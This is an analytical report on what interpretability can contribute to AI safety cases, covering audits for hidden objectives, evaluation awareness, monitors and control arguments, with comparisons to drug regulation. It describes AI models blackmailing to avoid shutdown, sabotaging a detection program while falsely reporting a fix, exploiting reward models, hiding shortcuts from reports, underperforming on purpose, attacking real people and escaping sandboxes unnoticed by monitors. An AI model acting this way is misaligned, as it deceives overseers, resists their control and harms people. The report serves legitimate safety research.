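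Software tests are useful but less complete, because a program can pass them all and still fail on an input they don't cover. A model can even learn to write code that detects the tests and returns the expected answers. Factual claims are somewhere in between, since web search can settle many of them, but its cost led Prasad and colleagues to use probes instead.

Human approval is more like a surrogate endpoint. It usually goes up when answers improve, but it can also go up when a model flatters people. OpenAI's use of user ratings probably contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. The simple model above assumes the correlation stays the same however hard developers search. In practice, the correlation may be weakest among the highest-scoring answers, because answers that score well through raters' mistakes would be concentrated there.

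Nobody has an easy-to-run and trustworthy test for whether a model would deceive its developers when it had a good reason to. Deception may be rare or hard to recognise, and models can detect tests, so selecting for models that appear honest may produce either honest models or ones that are just good at appearing honest.

Interpretability could improve the test without explaining a whole model. A probe that tracked deception better than a model's written answers do would raise $\rho$, much as knowledge of a disease can improve a drug screen. Someone would still have to measure how well the probe tracks deception. Arnold could test her best enzyme directly in the solvent, but researchers testing a deception probe mostly have only models that they trained to deceive, which may be easier to catch than models that deceive without such training.

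## What interpretability can predict and change in 2026

Many claims about a model's internal workings are easier to check than the accuracy of a deception probe. Someone who fully understands a network should be able to calculate its accuracy without running it, and by this standard researchers can almost completely explain networks with a few dozen weights. In large models, they often can't predict which of several similar features will affect an answer. Someone who has found the cause of a behaviour should also be able to change it, and researchers can change some behaviours in large models without fully explaining them.

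### Complete explanations of tiny networks

*AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes networks with 8 to 1,408 weights that researchers at the Alignment Research Center have tried to explain completely. The largest one they more or less understand has 32 weights. They also put a lot of work into explaining one with 432 weights, but failed.

Both networks read a list of numbers, one at a time, and have to find the position of the second largest. After each number $x_t$, the network updates the values $h_t$ of its neurons:

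$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{hh}\,h_{t-1} + W_{hi}\,x_t).$$

A third set of weights turns the final values into a score for each position.

The simplest version has two neurons and 10 weights, and takes lists of only two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$. The researchers understood it well enough to build a better one by hand. In their version, one neuron ends up with $x_1 - x_0$ and the other with $x_0 - x_1$, but each is active only if its value is positive. Only one is active at the end, and which one it is shows which number is smaller. The hand-built network never makes a mistake, while the trained one gets about one list in 13,000 wrong.

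For Hilton, explaining a network means estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its weights. The alternative is to run the network on $n$ random lists and count the correct answers, which gives the accuracy $p$ with a typical error of

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}.$$

The 432-weight network is right about 95.3% of the time, so testing it on 10,000 lists is enough to measure its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. Hilton would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate the accuracy equally well by reasoning from the weights, with the same amount of computation.

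This standard is stricter than most uses of interpretability need, but it suits estimating how often very rare failures happen, one of the hardest jobs in safety. A calculation from the weights could in principle estimate that rate with far less compute than the millions of tests a developer would otherwise need.

The researchers did understand parts of the 432-weight network. Some of its neurons work together to calculate the largest number so far with one position left out. Using this idea, they designed a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. It is more accurate than the trained network, which they could not fully explain, but it has 22 neurons instead of 16. This is some support for Krueger's view that developers should build on principles they understand instead of reverse-engineering what training produces. But the network's task was to find the second-largest number in a list,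 which people already knew how to do, and nobody knows how to write a chatbot by hand.

One reader who took up Hilton's challenge found a simple formula that matched some of the neurons' activity almost exactly, but had not yet looked at ten of the 16 neurons. Even an explanation that seems complete may need revision. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks that learn to combine the elements of a group, a mathematical structure such as the rotations of a shape. One team explained the networks' method in 2023. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, a third team showed that both were incomplete.

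### Predicting which feature matters

A large model has too many weights for this kind of calculation, so researchers usually ask narrower questions, such as which feature causes an answer. They normally describe a feature by the passages that activate it most strongly and the words it directly promotes. The May edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) shows that these descriptions can reveal little.

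When a Claude model answers a question about the colour of grass, two features related to green are active, and their descriptions look much the same. Suppressing the first changes the answer from green to red, but suppressing the second doesn't change it. The first activates features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", while the second activates features for the codes that programmers use to specify colours. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

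They then collected ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to have this effect. If the right feature came in place $r$ out of $m$, the ranking scored

$$\frac{r-1}{m-1},$$

so a perfect ranking scores 0 and random guessing averages 0.5. When Opus saw only the passages that activate each feature, it averaged 0.457. Adding the words that each feature promotes hardly helped (0.446). Passages together with the feature's strongest connections to later features gave 0.381, and all three kinds of information gave 0.355.

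In a group of four, this improvement would move the right feature's average rank from about 2.4 to about 2.1, compared with 2.5 for guessing. The researchers call the improvement modest, and ten groups is a small sample. They also chose features that looked alike, which made the test harder than usual. Even so, the standard descriptions were barely better than guessing, which is a reason for caution about any audit that uses labels to pick out suspicious features.

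The connections were more useful in a safety test in which a model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. The researchers found several features related to desperation, but only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. It was also the only one that made the model blackmail someone when strengthened.

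Auditors also have too many features to read, because a sparse autoencoder produces a separate list for every token. The June edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) tries averaging a model's activity over a whole message and finding features in the average. A judge model preferred the resulting descriptions of a message 77% of the time. But it picked the right message out of ten only 74% of the time using these features, compared with 95% using the ordinary ones. An auditor looking for one suspicious phrase might miss it in the average.

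### Editing facts and steering behaviour

Researchers have tried to edit facts in language models since at least 2022, when the ROME method was introduced. ROME first locates a fact by adding noise to part of a prompt so that the model no longer gives the answer, then restoring the original activity of one layer at a time. The layer that best restores the answer is supposed to hold the fact, and ROME slightly changes that layer's weights.

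In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether this kind of search shows where to edit a model. They found that it did not. Editing a different layer often worked as well or better, even though the search had correctly identified activity that affected the answer.

ROME and similar methods also had substantial side effects on the model's other abilities. According to Barez and colleagues, newer methods such as AlphaEdit and CrispEdit (2026) have largely reduced these and made the edits more effective. AlphaEdit's basic idea is to restrict the change to directions that other knowledge doesn't use. If the columns of $K_0$ are the activity patterns for facts that should stay the same, it chooses a change $\Delta W$ for which

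$$\Delta W K_0 = 0, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad (W + \Delta W)K_0 = W K_0.$$

The layer's output for all those patterns then stays the same. The doctors in Paris and London had no such precaution when they inserted a gene. But the precaution protects only what the patterns in $K_0$ represent, so an edit could still disturb something the editors did not include.

Developers can also change what a model believes by training it on invented documents. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that this sometimes, but not always, implants what looks like a genuine belief.

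Sparse autoencoders, which did worse than simple probes in Google DeepMind's comparison, have also been disappointing as tools for changing behaviour. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark from a group at Stanford, prompting a model controlled its behaviour better than adjusting autoencoder features did.

The best-known success of steering is also very simple. In the 2025 audit that Nanda and his colleagues admire, Anthropic's researchers tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising when it was being tested. They recorded the model's activity on a prompt describing a test and on another describing a conversation with a real user. They then subtracted the difference from the model's activity as it ran, and it seemed to stop treating the tests as tests. By Nanda's account, a single pair of prompts was enough.

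Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that researchers used a similar method on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. In six evaluations, they measured the model's suspicion by translating its activity into text. Adding the test direction increased the signs of suspicion in all six, and subtracting it reduced them. During the audit before the model's release, they had subtracted the direction in nine alignment tests. Six showed hardly any suspicion to begin with. In the other three, the signs of suspicion fell steadily as the researchers subtracted more.

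This makes tests more informative without making the model safer. The evidence is also indirect, because the company releases the model without the steering, and subtracting the direction may change more than the model's suspicion.

Barez and colleagues point out that steering can also fail without warning the developer, and that a direction derived from one set of examples often works less well on a related task. They recommend using steering to complement other methods.

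Developers might avoid some of these problems by deciding in advance where a model stores its knowledge, so that they don't have to search for it afterwards. Of all these results for language models, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, comes closest to design. Its method keeps knowledge that people could misuse inside particular modules, which developers can switch on or off.

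### Translating activity into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure how much information survives when their two copies of a model turn a piece of activity $h$ into words and the words into a reconstruction $\hat{h}$. If $\bar{h}$ is the average activity, the share of the variation that survives is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}.$$

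Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report scores of 0.6 to 0.8. They worried that the two copies might develop a private code, so they paraphrased the descriptions and translated them into French before reconstructing the activity. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The method was most convincing when researchers used it to trace a fault that nobody had planted. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. They suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English and answers left in the original language, and they found such examples in the data. The fault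 was more of a nuisance than a danger, and Potts could name no comparable success for safety in 2025.

The method can also help researchers judge a model's motives. In one case, they asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492. The right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 as if the tool had produced it. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. They mentioned deception only where the model gave the false report, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. A circuit analysis also found that the model had calculated the answer in advance.

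The descriptions also suggest that models suspect they are being tested far more often than they say so in writing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of suspicion on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations with users. Of the 16 evaluations that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied, ten showed signs of suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected anything.

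Nobody can check these figures against what the model believed, so the researchers could only check that the figures moved in the right direction. When they made the prompts in 11 evaluations more realistic, the signs of suspicion fell or stayed the same in every evaluation.

The method can also miss suspicion that the model states in writing. Describing one piece of activity takes hundreds of tokens, so the researchers sampled only 50 points in each transcript. In the blackmail test, they found less suspicion in the descriptions than in the model's own text, apparently because few of the 50 points fell near the passage where the model expressed it.

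The descriptions often contain false details. They might name a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. Broad themes and claims that recur over several tokens are more reliable. Researchers established this by comparing the descriptions with the text the model had read, but they can't check claims about the model's intentions this way.

*Activation oracles*, a related tool, are language models that answer questions about another model's internal activity. An auditor can ask one directly whether that activity represents the model's situation as a test. But a leading question can prompt a false answer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by ten percentage points.

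The choice of layer can matter even more. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tested an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. The oracle was right 41% of the time when it read activity three-quarters of the way through the model, and 6% of the time when it read activity halfway through. The researchers could choose the better layer because they knew the right answers, but an auditor usually doesn't know them.

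Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) point out another difficulty in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. An oracle may work out what text the model was reading and answer from that, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the oracle found anything the text didn't already reveal. They improved the training in four ways, but the oracles became only marginally more capable.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes models that researchers trained to hide a particular word. Oracles trained on those models' activity learned not to report the word. If a developer trains an oracle on a model that hides something, the lack of a report from the oracle may therefore be misleading.

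### What white-box tools added to audits

In the language and arithmetic cases, someone had already noticed strange behaviour. Auditors have a harder job when they don't know what is wrong with a model, or whether anything is. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a test in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who did not know the objective, to investigate the model.

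The objective was to get high scores from the reward model, a program that rates a language model's answers during training. The researchers taught the model about supposed flaws in such programs and then trained it to exploit some of them. According to *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, the model also exploited flaws that its training had not rewarded. In a later version, a made-up academic paper listed 52 flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and the researchers trained the model to exploit 47 of them.

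Three of the four teams found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and had no access to its weights or training data. The successful teams could search the training data as well as use white-box tools, so their success is not strong evidence for the tools alone. Anthropic later acknowledged that the interpretability tools had helped by leading auditors back to the documents that caused the behaviour. In follow-up work with AI agents as auditors, a sparse autoencoder helped only when its own training data included those documents, so it seems to have worked partly as a complicated way to search for them.

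In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed this advantage. They gave AI agents no access to the training data and trained the white-box tools only on general text. Agents that could read the model's activity as text found the objective in 12–15% of their audits. Agents without these text descriptions found it in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

The white-box method therefore helped, though agents using it still failed in at least 85% of audits. It helped them see that the model's odd behaviours had a common cause, but not find significantly more of those behaviours, which they could discover by talking to the model. When agents could search the documents from the model's early training, searching alone worked well and the descriptions added nothing.

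Auditors using only behavioural tools did very well on an easier problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, but did not train them to hide it from auditors. When an engineer asked one of these models to repair a program that checks for dangerous behaviour, the model made the program's detection functions return nothing and reported that it had fixed the problem.

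An automated agent tested the three saboteurs and two harmless models, producing about 2,100 transcripts. A human auditor then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and got all five right. The auditor estimated a more than 97% chance that each saboteur was trying to sabotage the company, and a less than 50% chance for each harmless model.

The agent's report and average scores identified only one saboteur. The agent had usually flagged the sabotage correctly in individual transcripts, but the averages obscured these warnings because all five models misbehaved in other ways. The human found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. The main problem was therefore how the agent summarised its evidence, and looking inside the models would not have fixed it.

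Treutlein and colleagues warn that their result covers only overt saboteurs. A model would be much harder to catch if it made deliberate errors look like honest mistakes, or if it behaved well whenever it suspected a test. White-box tools might help most in the second case, but this experiment can't show whether they would because none of the saboteurs was trained to behave that way.

Researchers can now compare the two kinds of tools on many more models. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 models with hidden behaviours and gives an AI agent one extra tool at a time, such as an activation oracle or a program that tries many different prompts. Because every agent has the same basic tools, researchers can measure what each extra one adds. Barez and colleagues report that, by this kind of measure, activation oracles have not clearly helped agents.

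Researchers planted the faults in all these games, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results can depend heavily on how they trained the model. The Russian answers are one case suggesting that white-box tools can help with natural faults, but that fault was obvious to anyone reading the output.

### From explanation to reliable control

Barez and colleagues conclude that many interpretability researchers rely on a "largely untested" assumption that understanding a model will make it safer. They credit the field with finding meaningful features and circuits and making targeted changes to behaviour. But many behaviours remain unexplained, methods often fail on unfamiliar inputs, and detailed analysis of the largest models is still too expensive. They think developers should use interpretability as one defence among several and ask whether a simpler method could do the same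 job.

They still expect looking inside models to be indispensable in the near term for diagnosing failures that behavioural tests miss. This seems right for evaluation awareness, since behavioural tests provide little evidence of it when a model conceals it. It is less clear for problems like the overt saboteurs, which auditors found by reading what the models wrote.

Even with perfect control over a model's behaviour, people would still have to decide what the model should do. Barez and colleagues observe that understanding the circuits behind a model's refusals lets someone change when it refuses, but doesn't show which requests it should refuse. The same methods can also make a model worse, because an editing technique precise enough to correct a false belief can implant one just as easily.

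## How much mechanistic understanding a safety case needs

Regulators approve some drugs even though nobody can explain how they work, so developers might be able to show that an AI model is safe without explaining how it works. Medical researchers have had decades to learn what can substitute for such an explanation, and an AI safety case would need substitutes that serve the same purposes.

### What medicine uses instead of a mechanism

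Since 1962, American law has required drug companies to show in well-controlled studies that a drug works, but not how it works. A drug's official label has a section for its mechanism, and if nobody knows the mechanism, the company has to say so there. The label for lithium, which American regulators approved for mania in 1970, still lists the mechanism as unknown.

Randomised trials can show that a drug is harmful even when nobody knows how it causes the harm. Chance decides who gets the drug and who gets a placebo or an older treatment, so a large difference in deaths between the groups almost certainly comes from the drug. Doctors discovered the harm from torcetrapib and from the heart drugs in CAST this way.

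Dose limits also work without a known mechanism. Doctors usually aim for 0.6 to 1.2 millimoles of lithium per litre of blood, and patients have regular blood tests because poisoning can begin at about 1.5. Doctors arrived at these numbers by treating people and watching what happened. Regulators approve a drug for a particular disease at a particular dose, much as a safety case covers a stated use.

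Surveillance after approval deals with harms too rare for trials to detect. International guidelines suggest that about 1,500 people should take a new long-term medicine before approval, at least 100 of them for a year. The $3/n$ rule for tests of a model applies here too. If none of the 1,500 people has a certain side effect, its rate is probably below one in 500. For a harm that takes a year to appear, the limit based on 100 people is three in 100.

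In August 1998, American regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants. Within a year, officials had 15 reports of a dangerous bowel blockage, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999. The risk was roughly one in 10,000, and only about 10,000 infants had received the vaccine in trials. The makers of the next two vaccines did not know exactly how RotaShield had caused the blockages, but each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants.

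Mechanistic knowledge still helps, especially when it concerns a known route to harm. Terfenadine, a hay fever drug, could cause a fatal heart rhythm in people who were also taking certain antifungal drugs or antibiotics. Researchers traced the problem to hERG, a potassium channel in heart cells. The liver normally breaks down terfenadine before much of it can block the channel, but the other drugs interfered with that breakdown.

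Since 2005, international guidelines have recommended that companies test new drugs on the hERG channel, whatever the drug is for. The test raises some false alarms. Verapamil, a common heart drug, blocks hERG but rarely causes the arrhythmia, because it also blocks a second channel, which offsets the effect. Even so, people who understood one route to harm could look for it in drugs whose benefits they couldn't explain. An internal detector for deception would similarly let people check for one kind of harm in a model that is mostly unexplained.

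### Where the comparison breaks down

AI developers have rough equivalents of all these safeguards. They can run tests, limit which files and systems a model may use, and monitor it after release. Unlike a hospital, they can run the three million clean tests needed to rule out a failure rate of one in a million. One failure in that many tests would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to only about 1.6 in a million.

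A failure rate of one in a million may still be too high. At 100 million conversations a day, it means 100 failures a day, which might be acceptable for rude replies but not for attacks on computer systems. A drug usually harms only the person who takes it, and a bad reaction in one patient doesn't cause one in another. But copies of a model share the same weights, so a prompt that makes one copy fail will probably work on the others, and people who want to misuse the model will pass that prompt around.

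Surveillance also works only if people can act on the first cases. Officials could withdraw RotaShield after 15 reports. If a model copied itself onto computers its developer doesn't control, even the first report might come too late to stop it.

The $3/n$ rule also assumes that the tests are independent, which is harder to arrange than it sounds. Developers often write a scenario and have another model generate many variations on it. If each scenario has $m$ variations and the results within a scenario have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ tests are worth only about

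$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose the three million tests consist of 1,000 scenarios with 3,000 variations each, and the correlation is only 0.1. They are then worth about 10,000 independent tests, enough to rule out a failure rate of about one in 3,300. Writing more scenarios would help far more than adding variations.

More tests also don't help if the model recognises them and behaves differently as a result. Drug trials don't have this problem, because a drug has the same chemistry inside and outside a trial.

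### When the model suspects a test

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study of how easily monitors can catch the most capable models misbehaving. A Chinese news account of the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that in 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation. The study's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

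Suppose that a test counts only if the model does not suspect it, and let $u$ be the share of such tests. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, a developer then needs

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p\,u}$$

tests with no failures. If $u$ is 4%, ruling out a rate of one in a million takes 75 million tests instead of three million. If the model always suspects a test, no number is enough.

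The figure of 75 million could be too low or too high. A model that considers whether it is in a test may still do what it would have done anyway, in which case most of the other 96% should count too. But the tests that raise no suspicion are probably not a random sample. They may be the ones with the fewest opportunities to do harm, and 75 million of those would reveal little about more dangerous situations.

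A developer needs to know how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. Anthropic has published more on how often its models suspect one than on how this affects what they do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's white-box review of Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript from an automated audit. In 43% of the transcripts, the model's internal activity appeared to connect awareness of a test to a particular choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that readers can't tell whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. This matters because a model that is slightly more polite during tests is a far smaller problem than one that delays sabotage until the tests are over.

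peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to measure the effect directly. Fable 5.2 is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. In a task designed to tempt it, the model cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, it cheated in only 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Anyone who saw only the labelled runs of Fable 5.2 would underestimate its cheating almost fivefold. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment.

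Anthropic also found that suppressing the internal signs of test awareness in one of its Mythos models increased deceptive behaviour, and by more than in its recent predecessors. These results suggest that a model's suspicion that it is being tested can substantially affect at least some of its behaviours.

Evaluation awareness matters less when a model behaves badly. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour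 in a test as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation. Evaluation awareness therefore weakens a clean record much more than a bad one, which is a problem for safety cases because they rely on clean records.

Leaving out the tests in which a model mentions its suspicion doesn't guarantee that it was unaware of being tested in the rest. Anthropic's alignment researchers chose their main case studies from audits in which the model never wrote that it was being evaluated. They said that this was far from enough to rule out subtler awareness, and that a simulated deployment never perfectly replicates a real one.

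White-box methods can help here. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, it ran most of the tests its argument depended on twice, once normally and once while suppressing the model's awareness that it was being tested (*Risk Report*, February 2026). If the results agree, and the suppression changed nothing else important, the developer has some reason to rely on tests that it would otherwise have to discard.

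### What an internal detector adds

A detector that looked for hidden objectives inside the model could provide evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour in tests. Its value depends on its *sensitivity* $s$, the share of models with hidden objectives that it catches, and on its false-alarm rate $f$, the share of harmless models that it flags. If $H$ means that the model has a hidden objective, a clear result changes the odds to

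$$\frac{P(H \mid \text{clear})}{P(\text{not } H \mid \text{clear})} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{1-s}{1-f}.$$

Suppose the developer initially puts the chance of a hidden objective at 1%, and the detector has 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate. Out of 10,000 models like this one, 100 would have a hidden objective, and the detector would miss 10 of them. It would also clear 9,405 of the 9,900 harmless models. The chance of a hidden objective after a clear result is therefore 10 in 9,415, or about 0.11%. With 50% sensitivity, the detector would miss 50 of the 100, and the chance after a clear result would be about 0.53%.

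An alarm from the better detector would raise the chance that the model is dangerous to only about 15%, because harmless models are so much more common that they cause most of the alarms. A developer would have good reason to investigate, but little reason to announce that the model was dangerous.

The better detector usefully cuts the suspicion by a factor of about nine. But to get from 1% to one in a million with a single detector, the developer would need one that catches about 99.99% of hidden objectives. To demonstrate that sensitivity at 95% confidence, the detector would have to catch every hidden objective in a test of about 32,000 models known to have them. AuditBench has 56 models with planted faults. If a detector caught every one, researchers could be confident only that its sensitivity was above about 95%. By the same calculation, the auditor who caught all three of Anthropic's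 overt saboteurs showed a success rate of at least 37%.

Combining several imperfect detectors could do better, but only if, as with monitors, they tend to miss different things.

### Why planted faults may be easier to find

Even a sensitivity of 95% would apply only to hidden objectives like the planted ones. Medical tests have the same problem. In 1969, researchers reported that a blood test for a protein called CEA had detected 35 of 36 colon cancers, but most of the patients had advanced disease. Later studies found that the test misses most early cancers, which doctors most want to find by screening. Doctors now use it mainly to follow diagnosed patients.

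Planted faults may resemble the advanced cancers. Researchers usually train a model hard on a few documents or examples, which could leave stronger and simpler traces than an objective a model picks up gradually from many kinds of training. In its February report, Anthropic described four exercises in which its staff or automated tools tried to catch deliberately misaligned models. The company had made a serious effort to hide the fault in only one exercise, which used a version of Haiku 3.5, a much weaker model than the one under assessment.

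In another exercise, an automated auditor identified seven of ten strange behaviours in versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5. One of the three it missed was a tendency to hold back effort on research, which can look like a lack of ability and is one of the behaviours Anthropic most needs to detect.

In one of the exercises, the fault was more like one that arises naturally. Anthropic trained four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 using realistic variants of its own training process, and they became subtly misaligned. The automated auditor rated all four as less aligned than comparison models, and a brief manual review found highly concerning deception in each. These results are encouraging, but the review also found concerning behaviour in the comparison models, and the exercise mainly tested behavioural methods.

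Developers look inside a model after its behaviour has passed many other checks, so any remaining hidden objective is one those checks missed. This selection effect could well make it harder to find than a typical planted fault. Suppose that half of all such objectives resemble the planted ones, and that the detector catches 90% of these but only 10% of the rest. Its overall sensitivity is then 50%. A developer who relied on the planted cases would report a remaining risk of 0.11% when the true figure was 0.53%.

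### Four claims and what each needs

A safety case doesn't have to show that a model has no hidden objective. It can make a claim that is easier to support, or claim only that the developer's safeguards would work even if the model were hostile. The table matches four common claims to this report's levels of understanding (describe, predict, change and design).

| Claim | Main evidence | Mechanistic understanding needed |
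|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Serious attempts to make it perform the task | Little or none, unless it might be holding back |
| It behaves well in tested conditions | Many varied and realistic tests | Enough description to tell whether it treats the tests as real |
| It has no hidden objective | Internal detectors, audits and training history | Prediction of behaviour from internal activity, confirmed by changing that activity |
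| It will behave well in new conditions | An explanation of why its good behaviour will continue | Prediction that holds well outside the tested conditions |

A developer can often show that a model lacks an ability without looking inside it. If experts with plenty of time and good tools can't get the model to design a weapon, a novice probably can't either. The usual mistake is not trying hard enough to draw out the ability. Anthropic tested how much Opus 4.6 could speed up a certain kind of program, and set a 300-fold improvement as the threshold for a task that would take a human expert 40 hours. The model achieved a 427-fold improvement with a new set of supporting tools, more than twice its result with the standard ones. An evaluator who had tried only the standard tools would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't reach the threshold.

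Claims about missing abilities also go out of date. Part of Anthropic's argument in February was that Opus 4.6 couldn't plan complex sabotage without writing its reasoning down, where monitors could read it. By December, according to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that AISI estimated would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best among the models tested was about six minutes.

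The same study measured whether models could escape from a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what they can do, without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of the attempts it made, while no earlier model in the study reached 15%. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex steps. The study is still a strong reason not to carry over a claim of inability from one model to the next.

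If a model might be deliberately underperforming, a claim that it lacks an ability also depends on what it is trying to do. White-box evidence could help, for instance by showing that the model had computed an answer it didn't give.

Showing that a model behaves well in tested conditions is mainly a statistical problem. The developer needs interpretability only to check the tests, and doesn't have to know why the model behaves well. A method that reliably detected whether the model suspected it was being tested would be enough, even if it revealed nothing else about the model.

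To support a developer's claim that the model has no hidden objective, researchers would have to do more than describe the model's internal activity. They would have to predict from that activity what the model will do, then change the activity and see whether the behaviour changes as expected. They would also need some idea of what an objective looks like inside a model, because otherwise a search that found nothing would be weak evidence that none exists. Researchers have met parts of this standard for a few planted objectives, but they haven't shown that they can find an arbitrary one.

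The hardest claim to support is that the model will behave well in new conditions. A model with no hidden objective today may still behave badly when it gets new tools, works with thousands of copies of itself or faces a situation nobody imagined. A developer would need to know which internal mechanisms produce the good behaviour and what would make them fail. The *lac* operon shows how hard this can be even when the parts are well known.

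None of the four claims strictly requires the ability to design a model, since a safety case is a judgement about a model that already exists. A developer who could design a model on understood principles, as Krueger would prefer, could support the hardest claim much more easily. But engineers can inspect a bridge without being able to design a better one, and a developer can make a safety case if they can predict the model's behaviour well enough.

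### What published frameworks ask for

Most published frameworks try to avoid depending on interpretability. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and three colleagues sorted arguments for safety into four kinds. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy, or that a credible AI adviser judges it to be safe. The first two arguments can rest on behavioural tests. Interpretability matters more once a model could cause a catastrophe and get around the controls, because the developer then has to argue that it is trustworthy.

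Later in 2024, Mikita Balesni and colleagues, from several AI safety organisations, proposed a framework for safety cases about scheming in particular. Their three main arguments are that the model can't scheme, that it couldn't do serious harm by scheming, and that the developer's controls would stop it. They treat evidence that the model is aligned with its developer as additional support. They acknowledge that many of the assumptions these arguments need had not been confidently met.

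Control arguments are the closest thing in AI to a dose limit. In a typical version, a red team acts as a hostile model and tries to get past the monitors and restrictions. If the team fails, the developer argues that the real model would fail too. This argument doesn't require knowing the model's goals, but it assumes that the red team is at least as good at evading the safeguards as the model. The sandbox results suggest that this assumption needs frequent checking.

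In the same year, Anthropic published three sketches of possible safety cases for models more capable than those it then had. Only one relies mainly on mechanistic interpretability. Of the others, one relies on control and one on the incentives that training creates.

### What white-box evidence did in 2026

Anthropic's risk reports and *system cards* (the long documents it publishes with new models) show how a company uses this evidence in practice. In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". It acknowledged that it did not understand its models' internal states well enough to assess the risk definitively by studying the model alone, just as neuroscientists can't rule out that a person is lying. Anthropic therefore combined several kinds of evidence, including the model's abilities, its training, its similarity to earlier models and the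 results of audits.

Interpretability researchers contributed several person-weeks of open-ended investigation. Anthropic thought they would probably, but not certainly, have found misaligned goals active in a broad range of situations. It did not think they would have found goals that activate only in situations they hadn't studied. In terms of the table, this is moderate evidence that the model has no hidden objective of the most pervasive kind, and very little evidence about new conditions.

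Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) shows white-box tools finding problems that weren't visible in the model's written output. In one coding task, the model found the finished solution in the project's history and used it, but didn't mention this in its final report. A probe for boredom happened to flag the transcript. When the researchers translated the model's internal activity into text, they found a description of reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice.

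The researchers also investigated whether the model was trying to satisfy whatever program graded its work during training. They found many signs of this in some coding environments, and the model put almost none of them into words. Simple probes supported the finding, but sparse autoencoders failed to measure it. When the researchers suppressed the model's awareness of a grader, it did fewer things that seemed meant for the grader, such as stating that it was following instructions, and its scores fell. The awareness was much weaker in transcripts of real use inside the company.

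This is a good example of white-box evidence meeting the standard for changing behaviour, although the researchers studied a somewhat different version of the model and the behaviours were mostly stylistic. In a safety case, it is mainly useful as a warning, because it shows that the model can distinguish training from real use and that some of its behaviour depends on the difference.

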